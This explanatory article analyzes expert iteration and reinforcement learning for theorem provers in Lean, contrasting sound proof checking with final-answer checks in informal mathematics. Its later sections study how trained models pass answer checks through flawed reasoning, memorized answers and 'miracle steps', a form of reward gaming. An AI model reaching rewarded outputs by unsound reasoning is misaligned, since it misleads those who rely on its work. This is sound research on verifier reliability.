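# Expert Iteration in Formal Theorem Proving as a Test of Self-Training with a Sound Verifier

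## What are expert iteration and a sound proof checker?

Expert iteration trains a model on its own successes. The model attempts a large set of problems, a filter keeps the attempts that pass some test, and developers retrain the model on those attempts. The retrained model then attempts the problems again and usually solves more of them, which provides more training data for the next round.

In formal theorem proving, the problems are theorems and the attempts are proofs, both written in a language that a computer can parse completely. The filter is a proof checker, a program that should accept a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Most recent work uses the checker Lean. A language model trained to write such proofs is called a prover.

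When a model trains on its own output, it learns to imitate any wrong solutions that the filter accepts. These errors are a natural explanation when training goes badly. A proof checker prevents nearly all of them, so any problems that remain must have another cause.

### One round of the loop

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly simple version of the loop. Its pool grew to 1.78 million formal statements (theorems in Lean with the proof left blank). Most were school and competition problems that language models had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical writing, a step called autoformalization.

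In a full pass over the pool, the current prover wrote 16 candidate proofs for each statement, about 28 million in all, and Lean checked every one. For each statement with at least one valid proof, the team kept one, chosen at random if there were several. They then fine-tuned a base model on the collection, which means they trained it further to produce the kept proof when given the statement. This model became the next prover. It attempted the statements again, and the team added its valid proofs to the collection and trained from the same base model again on the larger set. They did this eight times and ended with proofs of more than 800,000 statements.

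Checking took a substantial amount of compute. Generating the proofs for one pass took six hours on 64 GPUs, and checking them took ten hours on 8,000 CPUs.

Nobody had to supply a proof for any of these statements. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), who brought expert iteration to Lean, emphasized in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that the loop needs a set of statements, including some the model is able to prove, and finds the proofs itself.

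Implementations of expert iteration differ. Polu and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, started training from the same base model every round, while *ProofOptimizer* (2025) continues from the latest one. Its model rewrites existing proofs to make them shorter, and a rewrite becomes training data only if Lean accepts it and it is at least a fifth shorter than the original. *Compile to Compress* (2026) uses expert iteration to teach a prover to repair proofs. The prover revises its own failed proofs until one passes or the budget runs out, and the successful repairs go into the training set.

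The name is older than any of this and first meant something a little different. Anthony, Tian and Barber coined it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Their "expert" was a tree search, a procedure that looks ahead through many possible moves, and they tried it on the board game Hex. A neural network learned to imitate the moves the search chose, and the network then guided the next search, which made the search stronger. There was no pass/fail filter. The gain came from the search playing better than the network could alone. In most theorem proving, sampling plus checking fills the expert's role, since the one proof in 16 that passes is better than the model's typical attempt. (Polu and colleagues credit the method to a different 2017 paper, by Silver and colleagues, whose AlphaGo Zero program arrived at much the same idea independently.)

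### Lean and its kernel

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. It is a programming language and a proof assistant at once. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]
```

Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b, and `swap` is only a label. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step of the proof or call some automatic procedure. This proof has one tactic, `rw`, which rewrites the goal using `Nat.add_comm`, a fact from Lean's library that the order of addition does not matter. The left side becomes b + a, which matches the right side, so the proof is complete.

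Running the tactics produces a proof term, a complete proof in Lean's much smaller core language with every inference spelled out. Lean checks this term, so it doesn't have to rely on the tactics being correct. A person can also write the term directly. AXLE's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking tool, proves this same theorem with just the term `Nat.add_comm a b`.

In Lean's core language, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type "natural number". Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type. Lean's kernel does this check.

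Most of the trust in Lean rests on this separation between the tactics that build proofs and the kernel that checks them. Tactics can be large, complex programs, some of which run long searches, and any of them may have bugs. The kernel does no searching and only checks whether a finished term proves a given statement. A faulty tactic can therefore produce a bad term, but according to the official Lean reference manual, the bug does not threaten soundness. The same is true of a language model's mistakes, because the check does not depend on where a proof came from, so developers can let an unreliable model write millions of proofs. Programmers have also independently rewritten the kernel in other languages, so anyone who doubts one version can compare it with the others.

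The kernel checks the statement as written, but Lean cannot determine whether that statement means what its author intended, as the manual's chapter on validating proofs states explicitly. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, builds much of its account around the same distinction.

### Soundness, completeness and timeouts

For a problem x and an attempted solution y, let V(x, y) = 1 if y is a valid solution to x as stated, and let A(x, y) = 1 if the filter accepts y. Both are 0 otherwise. A filter is *sound* if it accepts only valid solutions (A = 1 implies V = 1) and *complete* if it accepts every valid solution (V = 1 implies A = 1). A false accept is an invalid solution that the filter accepts (A = 1, V = 0), and a false reject is a valid solution that it rejects (A = 0, V = 1).

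A filter can be sound without being complete, and vice versa. One that rejects everything is sound but useless. People who build proof checkers will give up some completeness to protect soundness. In a post on the Lean community's chat listing what a secure checking tool should do, Rute (2025) was willing to allow a few false rejects in cases the tool could not support, but no false accepts.

Time limits are an important source of false rejects in training. A pipeline that checks millions of proofs cannot wait indefinitely for each one, so it scores any proof that takes too long to check as a failure. This rejects some valid proofs, but it never lets an invalid proof into the training data, so timeouts do not affect soundness.

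A longer time limit would reduce these losses but not eliminate them. The *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean manual notes that someone can deliberately construct input on which the type checker never finishes, and that from outside this looks the same as a slow check. Some limit is therefore necessary, and because valid proofs can be arbitrarily long, any limit will exclude some of them.

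In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained the same prover with time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds to measure how the limit affects training. Five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often ran over and too few valid attempts earned a reward. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. Kim and Yun suspect that a tighter limit steers the model towards short, standard proofs that carry over better to new problems. Whether or not they are right, the experiment shows that false rejects can change what a model learns, for worse or occasionally for better.

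### Counting successes with pass@N

Researchers usually score a prover by pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) uses this formula.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a prover's chance per attempt is 5/16 on the first and 1/100 on the second.

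| Attempts (N) | First problem | Second problem | Expected pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1% | 16% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 28% | 64% |
| 512 | almost 100% | 99% | almost 100% |

The same model scores 16% or nearly 100% depending on N, so a pass rate is hard to interpret unless N is given. Pass@1 mostly reflects how reliably the model solves problems that are easy for it, while pass@512 depends on whether it can produce rare solutions at all.

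Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of the miniF2F test set at pass@32, or about 140 of its 244 formalized competition problems. This was a leading result for an open model in early 2025. The benchmark now has little room left for improvement. Jiang and colleagues list a July 2025 system, Seed-Prover, that solved 243 of the 244 problems with a much more elaborate search.

The figure of 5/16 comes from a real case. Lin and colleagues gave their prover two Lean versions of one exercise, which was to show that if the base-10 logarithm of x is negative, then x lies between 0 and 1. The prover succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts on one version and in none on the other, and they attributed the gap to the style of formalization. A simpler explanation is that the second version is false. Lean's mathematical library defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so x = −0.5 satisfies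 the second version's assumptions but not its conclusion. Here p is zero, and a sound checker will reject every attempt, however large N is.

### Learning from failures as well

Many provers now train by reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward, either after expert iteration or in place of it. The common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of attempts at one problem and gives each a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Each attempt's weight is r minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of attempts with positive weight and lowers that of attempts with negative weight, within limits that keep any single update small. If 5 attempts in 16 pass, each success has a weight of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.7. If only 1 in 16 passes, that success has a weight of about +3.9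 and each failure about −0.3. If all pass or none do, every weight is zero and the problem contributes no training signal that round. In these terms, expert iteration gives each kept proof a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0, so in Lin and colleagues' version a statement that the prover solves every time still supplies a training example. Both methods train a model on its own attempts and rely on a filter to separate valid proofs from invalid ones, so in both, a false accept leads training to make an invalid solution more likely.

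### The informal counterpart, and what the comparison can show

Researchers also use this loop in informal mathematics, where the model writes its solution in ordinary language and symbols. STaR, from 2022, is a well-known early example. No kernel can check such a solution, so the filter usually compares the final answer with a known one or uses another model to judge the solution. Either method can accept bad reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so a filter that checks only the answer would accept the solution for training.

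Suppose progress in the informal loop stalls after a few rounds, or the solutions all start to look alike. False accepts are an obvious possible cause, but they occur in practically every informal run, so watching more informal runs won't show whether they are to blame. The formal loop can serve as a control because it follows much the same procedure without false accepts. He and colleagues chose formal mathematics for studying training algorithms on similar grounds, describing Lean as a perfect verifier. If the same fault appears in the formal loop, false accepts cannot be its only cause, though they may still make it worse in the informal loop.

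The opposite result is weaker evidence. A fault that appears only in informal training fits the theory that false accepts cause it, but the two settings also differ in their problems, their models and the form of their solutions, and any of these could be responsible. Lean is also not quite perfect as training pipelines use it, because a checker with a time limit rejects some valid proofs. A fault that persists in the formal loop may therefore still come from the filter's false rejects.

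## Which failures should a sound filter remove, and which should it leave?

A small model of the loop predicts much of what should change when a sound filter replaces a faulty one. Take a single problem. Let p be the chance that an attempt is valid, and let q be the chance that an attempt is invalid but passes the filter. Assume that the filter accepts every valid attempt. A fraction p + q of attempts then pass, and the invalid share of the training data for this problem is

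q / (p + q)

For a sound filter q is zero, and so is the invalid share.

### False accepts concentrate on hard problems

If a filter accepts 2% of invalid attempts and the model solves a problem half the time, q is 0.01 and about 2% of the accepted attempts are invalid. With the same filter, if the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, q is almost 0.02 and about 95% of the accepted attempts are invalid. The share is higher because nearly every attempt on the harder problem is invalid, so the 2% that get through far outnumber the valid ones.

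The average error rate hides this. If the model makes 32 attempts at each of these two problems, on average about 16 valid attempts and one invalid one will pass, and nearly all the valid ones will come from the easier problem. Almost everything the model learns from the hard problem will be wrong, yet anyone who checked the pooled data by hand would find only about 6% of it invalid, which may sound tolerable.

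The point where invalid examples start to outnumber valid ones is also the threshold in a theorem about model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes and learns from another model's labels. Suppose a share e of those labels is wrong, and a filter that judges each example independently keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if e is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ) and perfectly inaccurate if e is above it. At that threshold, half of the accepted labels are wrong. If the filter keeps every correct label and 2% of the wrong ones, the classifier still becomes perfectly accurate when up to 98% of the original labels are wrong. With a sound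 filter, ψ is zero and the threshold is 1, so the labelling model only needs to be right occasionally.

This result is all-or-nothing because there are only two labels and the classifier always gives the likelier one, so even a slim majority of correct labels produces a perfect score. A prover samples its proofs and would reproduce invalid ones roughly as often as they appeared in its training data. The damage to provers should therefore be gradual, but still worst where p is small. If false accepts are a major problem in informal training, a sound filter should help most on problems that the model rarely solves.

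### Exact imitation stops improving after one round

Suppose retraining worked perfectly. The new model would write each accepted attempt exactly as often as it appeared among the accepted attempts, and would write nothing else. If π₀(y) is the old model's probability of writing attempt y, and A(y) is 1 if the filter accepts y and 0 if not, the new model's probability is

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · A(y) / (p + q)

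Everything the new model writes passes the filter. A second round would remove nothing, so π₂ is the same as π₁.

On the hard problem, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.02, that one round raises the chance of a valid attempt from 0.1% to 4.8%. But every attempt now passes the filter, and more rounds won't change the pass rate or the chance of a valid attempt. The formula scales up the probability of every accepted attempt by the same factor, so invalid attempts that pass still outnumber valid ones 20 to 1. Any attempt that started with zero probability also stays at zero.

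Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved a more general version in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). In their setting, people choose their favourite from several generated images and the next model trains on the choices. Repeated retraining converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward images and rescaled to sum to one. With a reward of 1 for accepted attempts and 0 for the rest, this limit is π₁.

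Their loop needs many rounds to get there, because a higher reward makes an image more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. When people choose from a very large number of images, each round multiplies the odds of a reward-1 output by about 2.7, so raising its probability from 0.1% to 99% takes about 12 rounds. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution, fits unlimited data perfectly and starts with some probability on the best outputs.

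*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a linear regression model in which the filter's mistakes also determine the endpoint. The filter has its own estimate of the numbers the model is trained to learn, and accepts data that roughly agree with it. Repeated retraining pulls the model towards the filter's estimate, so early gains stall or even reverse unless that estimate is correct. A stricter filter changes how fast this happens but not where it ends. To make the proof tractable, the paper assumes that the inputs are fixed along perpendicular directions, which would not be true of real training data.

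In exact imitation, the ratio of invalid to valid attempts persists only if the filter makes the same mistake on the same attempt every time. If it accepted a random 2% of invalid attempts, those that passed in the first round would have to pass again in the second, and each further round would cut the ratio by a factor of 50. On the hard problem, the invalid share would fall from 95% to 29% and then to less than 1%. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a mathematical model of GRPO. Under random errors, invalid attempts die out as long as the filter passes them less often than valid ones, and the errors only slow learning.

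Final-answer checks mostly make repeatable mistakes, though. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes will pass every time. In the controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), consistent false accepts sometimes stalled training or ruined the model, even when they were rare at the start.

### Gains beyond the first round

Exact imitation brings no further gains after one round, so any loop that keeps improving must have another source of improvement. Real loops often keep improving. For example, the prover in *OptProver* (2026) gained most in its first round of expert iteration but still made smaller gains in later rounds.

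Search is one possible source of new proofs for the model to imitate. In Polu and colleagues' system, a search program repeatedly picked a promising unfinished part of a proof and sampled eight possible next steps from the model, up to 512 times per search. This can assemble proofs that the model would almost never write in a single attempt. As in the original expert iteration for Hex, each retrained model strengthens the next search, so each round provides something new to imitate.

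Without a checker, a model can search for the answers it considers most likely and train on those. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They proved that if the starting model already gives enough probability to the best responses, fine-tuning on the best of many samples works and is close to the most efficient method possible in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can work without that condition. Here "best" means most probable according to the model, so the theorem guarantees correct answers only to the extent that the model gives them the highest probability.

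A model can generate a good answer without rating it the most probable. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard task in linear algebra. When a search kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1% of the correct answer for 60% of the matrices. The candidate that the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%, slightly worse than without the search, so finding the good answers required an external check.

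Gains also come from generalization between problems, which a model of a single problem leaves out. A neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on a proof of one theorem can raise the chance of proving another. A problem's p can rise from 0.001 to 0.01 even if the training data includes no proof of that problem. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) demonstrated this with arithmetic and mazes, where models progressed from easy problems to hard ones without receiving correct answers to the hard ones.

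The order of the problems can matter too. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles involving different numbers of people. Average accuracy rose from 31.0% to 41.2% when the model trained on easy and hard puzzles together, and to 44.8% when it trained on the easy ones first. The paper suggests that starting with easy puzzles reduces the filter's errors, as q/(p + q) would predict. But this order also helped when an oracle supplied the feedback, so fewer filter errors can't be the whole explanation.

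### What remains when q is zero

With a sound filter and unlimited attempts, one round of exact imitation would make every attempt valid on any problem where p is above zero. The remaining failures in this model therefore come from problems where p is zero and from limited attempts.

Hard problems often add no training data. With p = 0.001 and 32 attempts, the chance of finding at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.999^32, or about 3%. With a schedule like Goedel-Prover's, which makes 16 attempts per round for eight rounds, the chance would be about 12% if p never improved. The faulty filter from earlier would accept at least one attempt in about half of all batches of 32, but that attempt would nearly always be invalid. On problems this hard, a sound filter mainly removes invalid proofs without leaving any valid ones to train on, so it keeps the model from learning errors but doesn't teach it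 how to solve the problem.

Researchers can avoid the issue by choosing problems that the model has a reasonable chance of solving. He et al. started with about 140,000 formal statements and used only around 10,000 that an earlier, very compute-intensive search had shown to be provable. This makes training more efficient, but researchers can learn little from the results about problems that are out of the model's reach.

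Easy problems supply far too much of the data. In 32 attempts at each problem, a model will find about 29 valid proofs for a problem it solves 90% of the time and about one for a problem it solves 3% of the time. The same imbalance is well documented in informal mathematics. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular training set of model-written solutions to competition problems, filtered by final answer. The set had no accepted solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

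One of their remedies was to keep sampling until each problem had 40 solutions with the correct answer, up to a limit on the number of attempts. Models trained on the resulting data clearly outperformed models trained on data from the usual method. With the faulty filter from the earlier example, though, about 38 of the 40 accepted solutions to the p = 0.001 problem would be invalid. Giving the two problems equal weight would raise the invalid share of the pooled data from 6% to 49%. A sound filter would accept no invalid solutions, so extra attempts at hard problems should be more worthwhile in formal training than in informal training.

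Keeping a single proof per statement, as Lin and colleagues did, reduces the imbalance with less compute. With 16 attempts, a problem with p = 0.9 almost always contributes its one proof and a problem with p = 0.03 does so about 39% of the time, so the ratio falls from 30:1 to less than 3:1. Reinforcement learning has a similar imbalance. In Rad and colleagues' model with a perfect filter, the success rate changes at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), about 4,000 times faster at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.001.

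Even a filter that measures errors exactly can favour what a model already does well. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies linear regression with a filter that accepts any answer within a set distance of the truth. If the starting model's errors are large compared with the random variation in its answers, the filter mostly selects examples that the model already fits well, and retraining on them may bring little improvement. If training updates only some of the parameters, a stricter filter can increase the final error, partly because fewer examples pass. The result is only suggestive for theorem proving, because linear regression is a very different task and Lean has no such adjustable tolerance.

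Rare kinds of proof can disappear by chance. Suppose one style makes up 1% of a model's valid proofs of some theorem. A sample of 32 valid proofs will miss it about 72% of the time (0.99^32), and a model that imitates that sample exactly will never produce it again. If the style appears once, its share rises to about 3%. Its share still averages 1% across runs, but within each run it changes at random from round to round until the style either vanishes or displaces all the others. Lean accepts every valid style equally, so the filter does not counteract this.

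Biologists call the same process genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that repeatedly replacing a population with a random sample of itself is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. If diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen proofs differ in style, its expected value after t rounds is its starting value times (1 − 1/n)^t, where n is the sample size. With 32 valid proofs per round, half the diversity is gone after about 22 rounds. With only one proof per theorem, it is all gone after the first round, though in practice a prover also learns from the proofs of other theorems, which may use the missing style.

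### Where real training departs from the model

In simulations from *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, neural networks gave some probability to items missing from their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than expected from drift alone but kept producing spurious items.

Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so no proof is strictly impossible for them to produce. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore look at which problems a model can solve within a fixed number of attempts. Training can make a problem solvable within that limit by raising the model's chance of success on each attempt. If no attempt at that problem has been accepted, the increase would have to come from generalization or search.

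Many implementations of expert iteration also include safeguards against drift. Polu and colleagues restarted from the same base model each round, and they removed duplicate proof steps across all rounds, a step they found important for stable training. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes expert iteration with the same restarts on informal mathematics. The model's solutions shifted towards one dominant format more slowly than under reinforcement learning, and the paper suggests that the restarts may help preserve diversity. The model also learned less, consistently scoring below one trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

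Training on one problem can help or hurt the model's attempts at others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of attempts even on questions the model had never solved, which could not happen if training on each problem affected only that problem.

Reinforcement learning departs furthest from exact imitation, because it can concentrate a model on one kind of solution much faster than chance would. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the objective rewards the total probability of correct answers and places no constraint on how that probability is divided among them. The updates then favour whatever is already common. Let y_i be the share of valid attempts that use style i. In Rad and colleagues' model, y_i changes at a rate proportional to

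y_i · (y_i − Σ y_j²)

where the sum runs over all valid styles. If two styles have shares of 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.52, so the first grows and the second shrinks until only the first is left. Exact imitation with unlimited samples would leave them at 60% and 40%.

That calculation averages out the randomness of sampling. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) includes the randomness and proves that, when several options are equally good and the reward is perfect, GRPO with small enough updates still ends up using only one of them. With limited samples, that option may not be the one that was most common at the start. The proof gives each option its own adjustable score, which greatly simplifies a language model. But He and colleagues saw something similar in Lean, where GRPO improved their prover's pass@N for small N and reduced it for large N.

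*Weight Ensembling* also analyzes a common countermeasure, the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. For REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, the good options end up in the same proportions as at the start if training with the penalty converges. In this simplified setting, the penalty can therefore prevent collapse but cannot make the model more varied than it was at the start. How much a prover narrows should depend heavily on the training method, even when the filter is perfect.

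## What do final-answer checks let through in informal mathematics?

Informal problems usually come with an answer key, so the simplest filter compares the model's final answer with the key. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a self-training loop on this check. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, a few worked examples and had it write a solution to every question in a training set. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the solutions whose final answers matched the key, used the resulting model to write the next round of solutions, and repeated the process until scores levelled off.

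Nothing in this loop checks the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that solutions with right answers are better than solutions with wrong ones. That is surely true on average, but a filter that keeps only solutions with right answers can still accept a lot of bad reasoning.

STaR's training loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems. To get past this, STaR put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify it, a step called rationalization. If the model's solution ended in that answer, STaR added the solution to the training set without the hint, as though the model had worked it out unaided.

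The answer check filters out almost no unsound reasoning at this step. An unaided right answer is some evidence of sound reasoning, but a model that has seen the answer can copy it after any reasoning at all. These are also the problems that the model has just failed, where sound solutions are rarest. A prover working in Lean can't take this shortcut, because it still has to supply the proof even though the formal statement usually contains the answer.

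Rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It made little difference on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K (10.1% without it, 10.7% with it), where it supplied hardly any of the training data. Both GSM8K scores beat the 5.8% that GPT-J reached when fine-tuned to give answers with no working, so the loop was useful even though its filter checked only final answers.

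Zelikman and colleagues also found that when they sampled solutions more randomly to collect more right answers, more of the answers that passed the filter came from wrong reasoning, and the trained models got worse. On addition problems, the written working became nonsense and the models stopped improving. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning on tasks where a guess is often right, such as choosing between two options.

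Later loops kept the same filter. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the procedure and lists four papers that adopted it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method as sampling or searching for solutions, keeping those with correct answers, and training on the ones that a second model scores highest. In informal mathematics, reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward usually relies on the same final-answer check.

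### Wrong routes to the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified flawed solutions that pass a final-answer check. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward for the final answer, and collected four of its solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated initial categories, and four annotators with advanced training in mathematics read the solutions and revised the categories.

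| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
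| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one of their problems, a point goes through six rounds of the same three moves: a reflection in the x-axis, a shift up by 2 and a reflection in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model worked backwards but mistook each move for a whole round. It undid the last reflection and labelled the result, (7, −1), as the point after five rounds, then undid the shift and labelled (7, −3) as the point after four. After undoing six moves, it had undone only two rounds, but it gave the point it had reached, (−7, −1), as the start.

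That answer is correct. A full round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so any even number of rounds returns the point to where it started. This fact doesn't appear in the solution. With four rounds instead of six, the same method would have given (−7, 3), but the correct answer would still have been (−7, −1).

Other accepted solutions have hardly any reasoning to check. Wang and colleagues reproduce one that Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model, wrote for a problem about pairs of subsets. Under a series of headings, the solution lists plans to derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio. It never includes the formula, but it ends with the correct answer, 245.

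The model may have remembered some of these answers. To test this, Mang and colleagues made their model answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. On the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues consider memorization a likely contributor, though they note that they found only a correlation. If they are right, these false accepts are repeatable, because a memorized answer will match the key every time.

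### How many accepted solutions are flawed

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and asked Claude to audit the reasoning. Claude judged 26.28% of the solutions with right answers to be flawed, under strict instructions that counted a skipped step as a flaw. Ye and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts and call the audit an approximate signal.

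Human annotators have found rates both above and below that figure. Mang and colleagues' annotators labelled 859 right-answer solutions from two trained models and marked 304 (35%) as flawed. Wang and colleagues' annotators found rates of 16% for one small mathematical model and 26% for another on 90 AIME problems. A separate model had already picked those solutions as the most promising of 256 attempts at each problem.

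Some of the spread comes from different definitions of a flaw. Another of Mang and colleagues' models solved the reflection problem properly by noticing that two rounds cancel out, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary final check. Their scheme counts this as a flaw. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

Model judges add errors of their own. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on the 859 labelled solutions. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 flawed ones but also flagged 93 that the annotators considered sound, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The paper reports a precision of 98% and concludes that Gemini makes very few false accusations, but that figure is the share of Gemini's approved solutions that were sound. On MATH, the easiest of the four benchmarks, Gemini flagged 94 solutions,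 while the annotators found only 44 flawed.

Over-flagging distorts the estimate most when few solutions are flawed. Gemini wrongly flagged about 17% of sound solutions, and a judge with that error rate would report roughly 26% of solutions as flawed even if the true figure were 12%. Claude was probably less severe, because it flagged only 8% of a trained model's solutions elsewhere in Ye and colleagues' paper, but the 26% estimate is still uncertain.

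Other judges did worse when Wang and colleagues tested several models on 453 human-labelled items, and even GPT-4o performed poorly. They also examined the internal activations of the models that wrote the solutions. Correct and incorrect solutions formed fairly distinct clusters, but flawed solutions with right answers were scattered across both, which suggests that such solutions are inherently hard to detect.

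### When a right answer is good evidence

One argument for answer checks is that most competition answers are hard to reach by accident, so a correct answer is still good evidence of sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues' human labels make it possible to test this argument separately for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Solutions with right answers | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 14% |
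| AIME | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

The reply holds up well on MATH, where six out of seven right answers came with sound reasoning. On OlympiadBench, whose problems are much harder, a right answer was slightly more likely to come with a flawed solution than a sound one. The trend is not perfectly regular, since flaws were more common on the AMC than on the harder AIME, but there were only 71 AIME solutions. Wang and colleagues also found that flaws became more common as benchmarks got harder, as the contamination formula predicts.

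A large range of possible answers protects less against flawed solutions than it seems to. A blind guess on the AIME has a one in a thousand chance of being right, yet 41% of the accepted AIME solutions were flawed, because flawed reasoning is rarely a blind guess. A model that assumes the largest triangle is equilateral, or trusts a pattern after three cases, will often get the right answer. Someone who only wants answers might reasonably be happy with such methods, but by Lean's standard of proof the solutions are false accepts because they don't establish their conclusions.

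Extra attempts make the problem worse on hard questions. With 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the model that Mang and colleagues trained on final answers reached a right answer on 57.9% of the problems. Gemini approved the reasoning of at least one right-answer solution on only 26.7%. On more than half of the problems that appeared solved, Gemini rejected every solution with the right answer. The 26.7% figure could be too low, because Gemini rejects some sound solutions, or too high, because it approves about 3% of flawed ones and has many chances to do so in a thousand attempts.

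Stronger models make fewer of these errors, but it is hard to tell how many fewer. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their small model had solved only by flawed reasoning and gave them to leading models of September 2025. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are for problems chosen to provoke flaws, and o4-mini's solutions were so terse that annotators sometimes struggled to assess them. Wang and colleagues tested a model that reasons at length before writing up its answer and found errors in only 2 of 69 solutions with correct answers, but many write-ups left out too much to verify.

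### What training on final answers does to the flaws

Ye and colleagues describe the incentive with a short formula. Let α be the share of attempts with sound reasoning and ε the chance that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer. If sound reasoning always gets there, the average reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

Training can increase the acceptance rate by making sound reasoning more common (raising α) or by making flawed reasoning more likely to reach the correct answer (raising ε). The first reduces the flawed share of accepted solutions, and the second increases it. If ε stays at 15%, raising α from 30% to 60% cuts the flawed share from 26% to 9%. An answer check can therefore teach sound reasoning even though it also rewards some flawed reasoning.

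The measurements are mixed. After Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on final answers alone, Claude judged 8% of its right-answer solutions flawed, down from 26% before training. But the 8% comes from test problems and the 26% from a different sample, which may explain part of the drop. In STaR, crowdworkers compared explanations for commonsense questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and they tended to prefer the later ones. This is mild evidence of improvement, although the crowdworkers may have found some invalid explanations persuasive.

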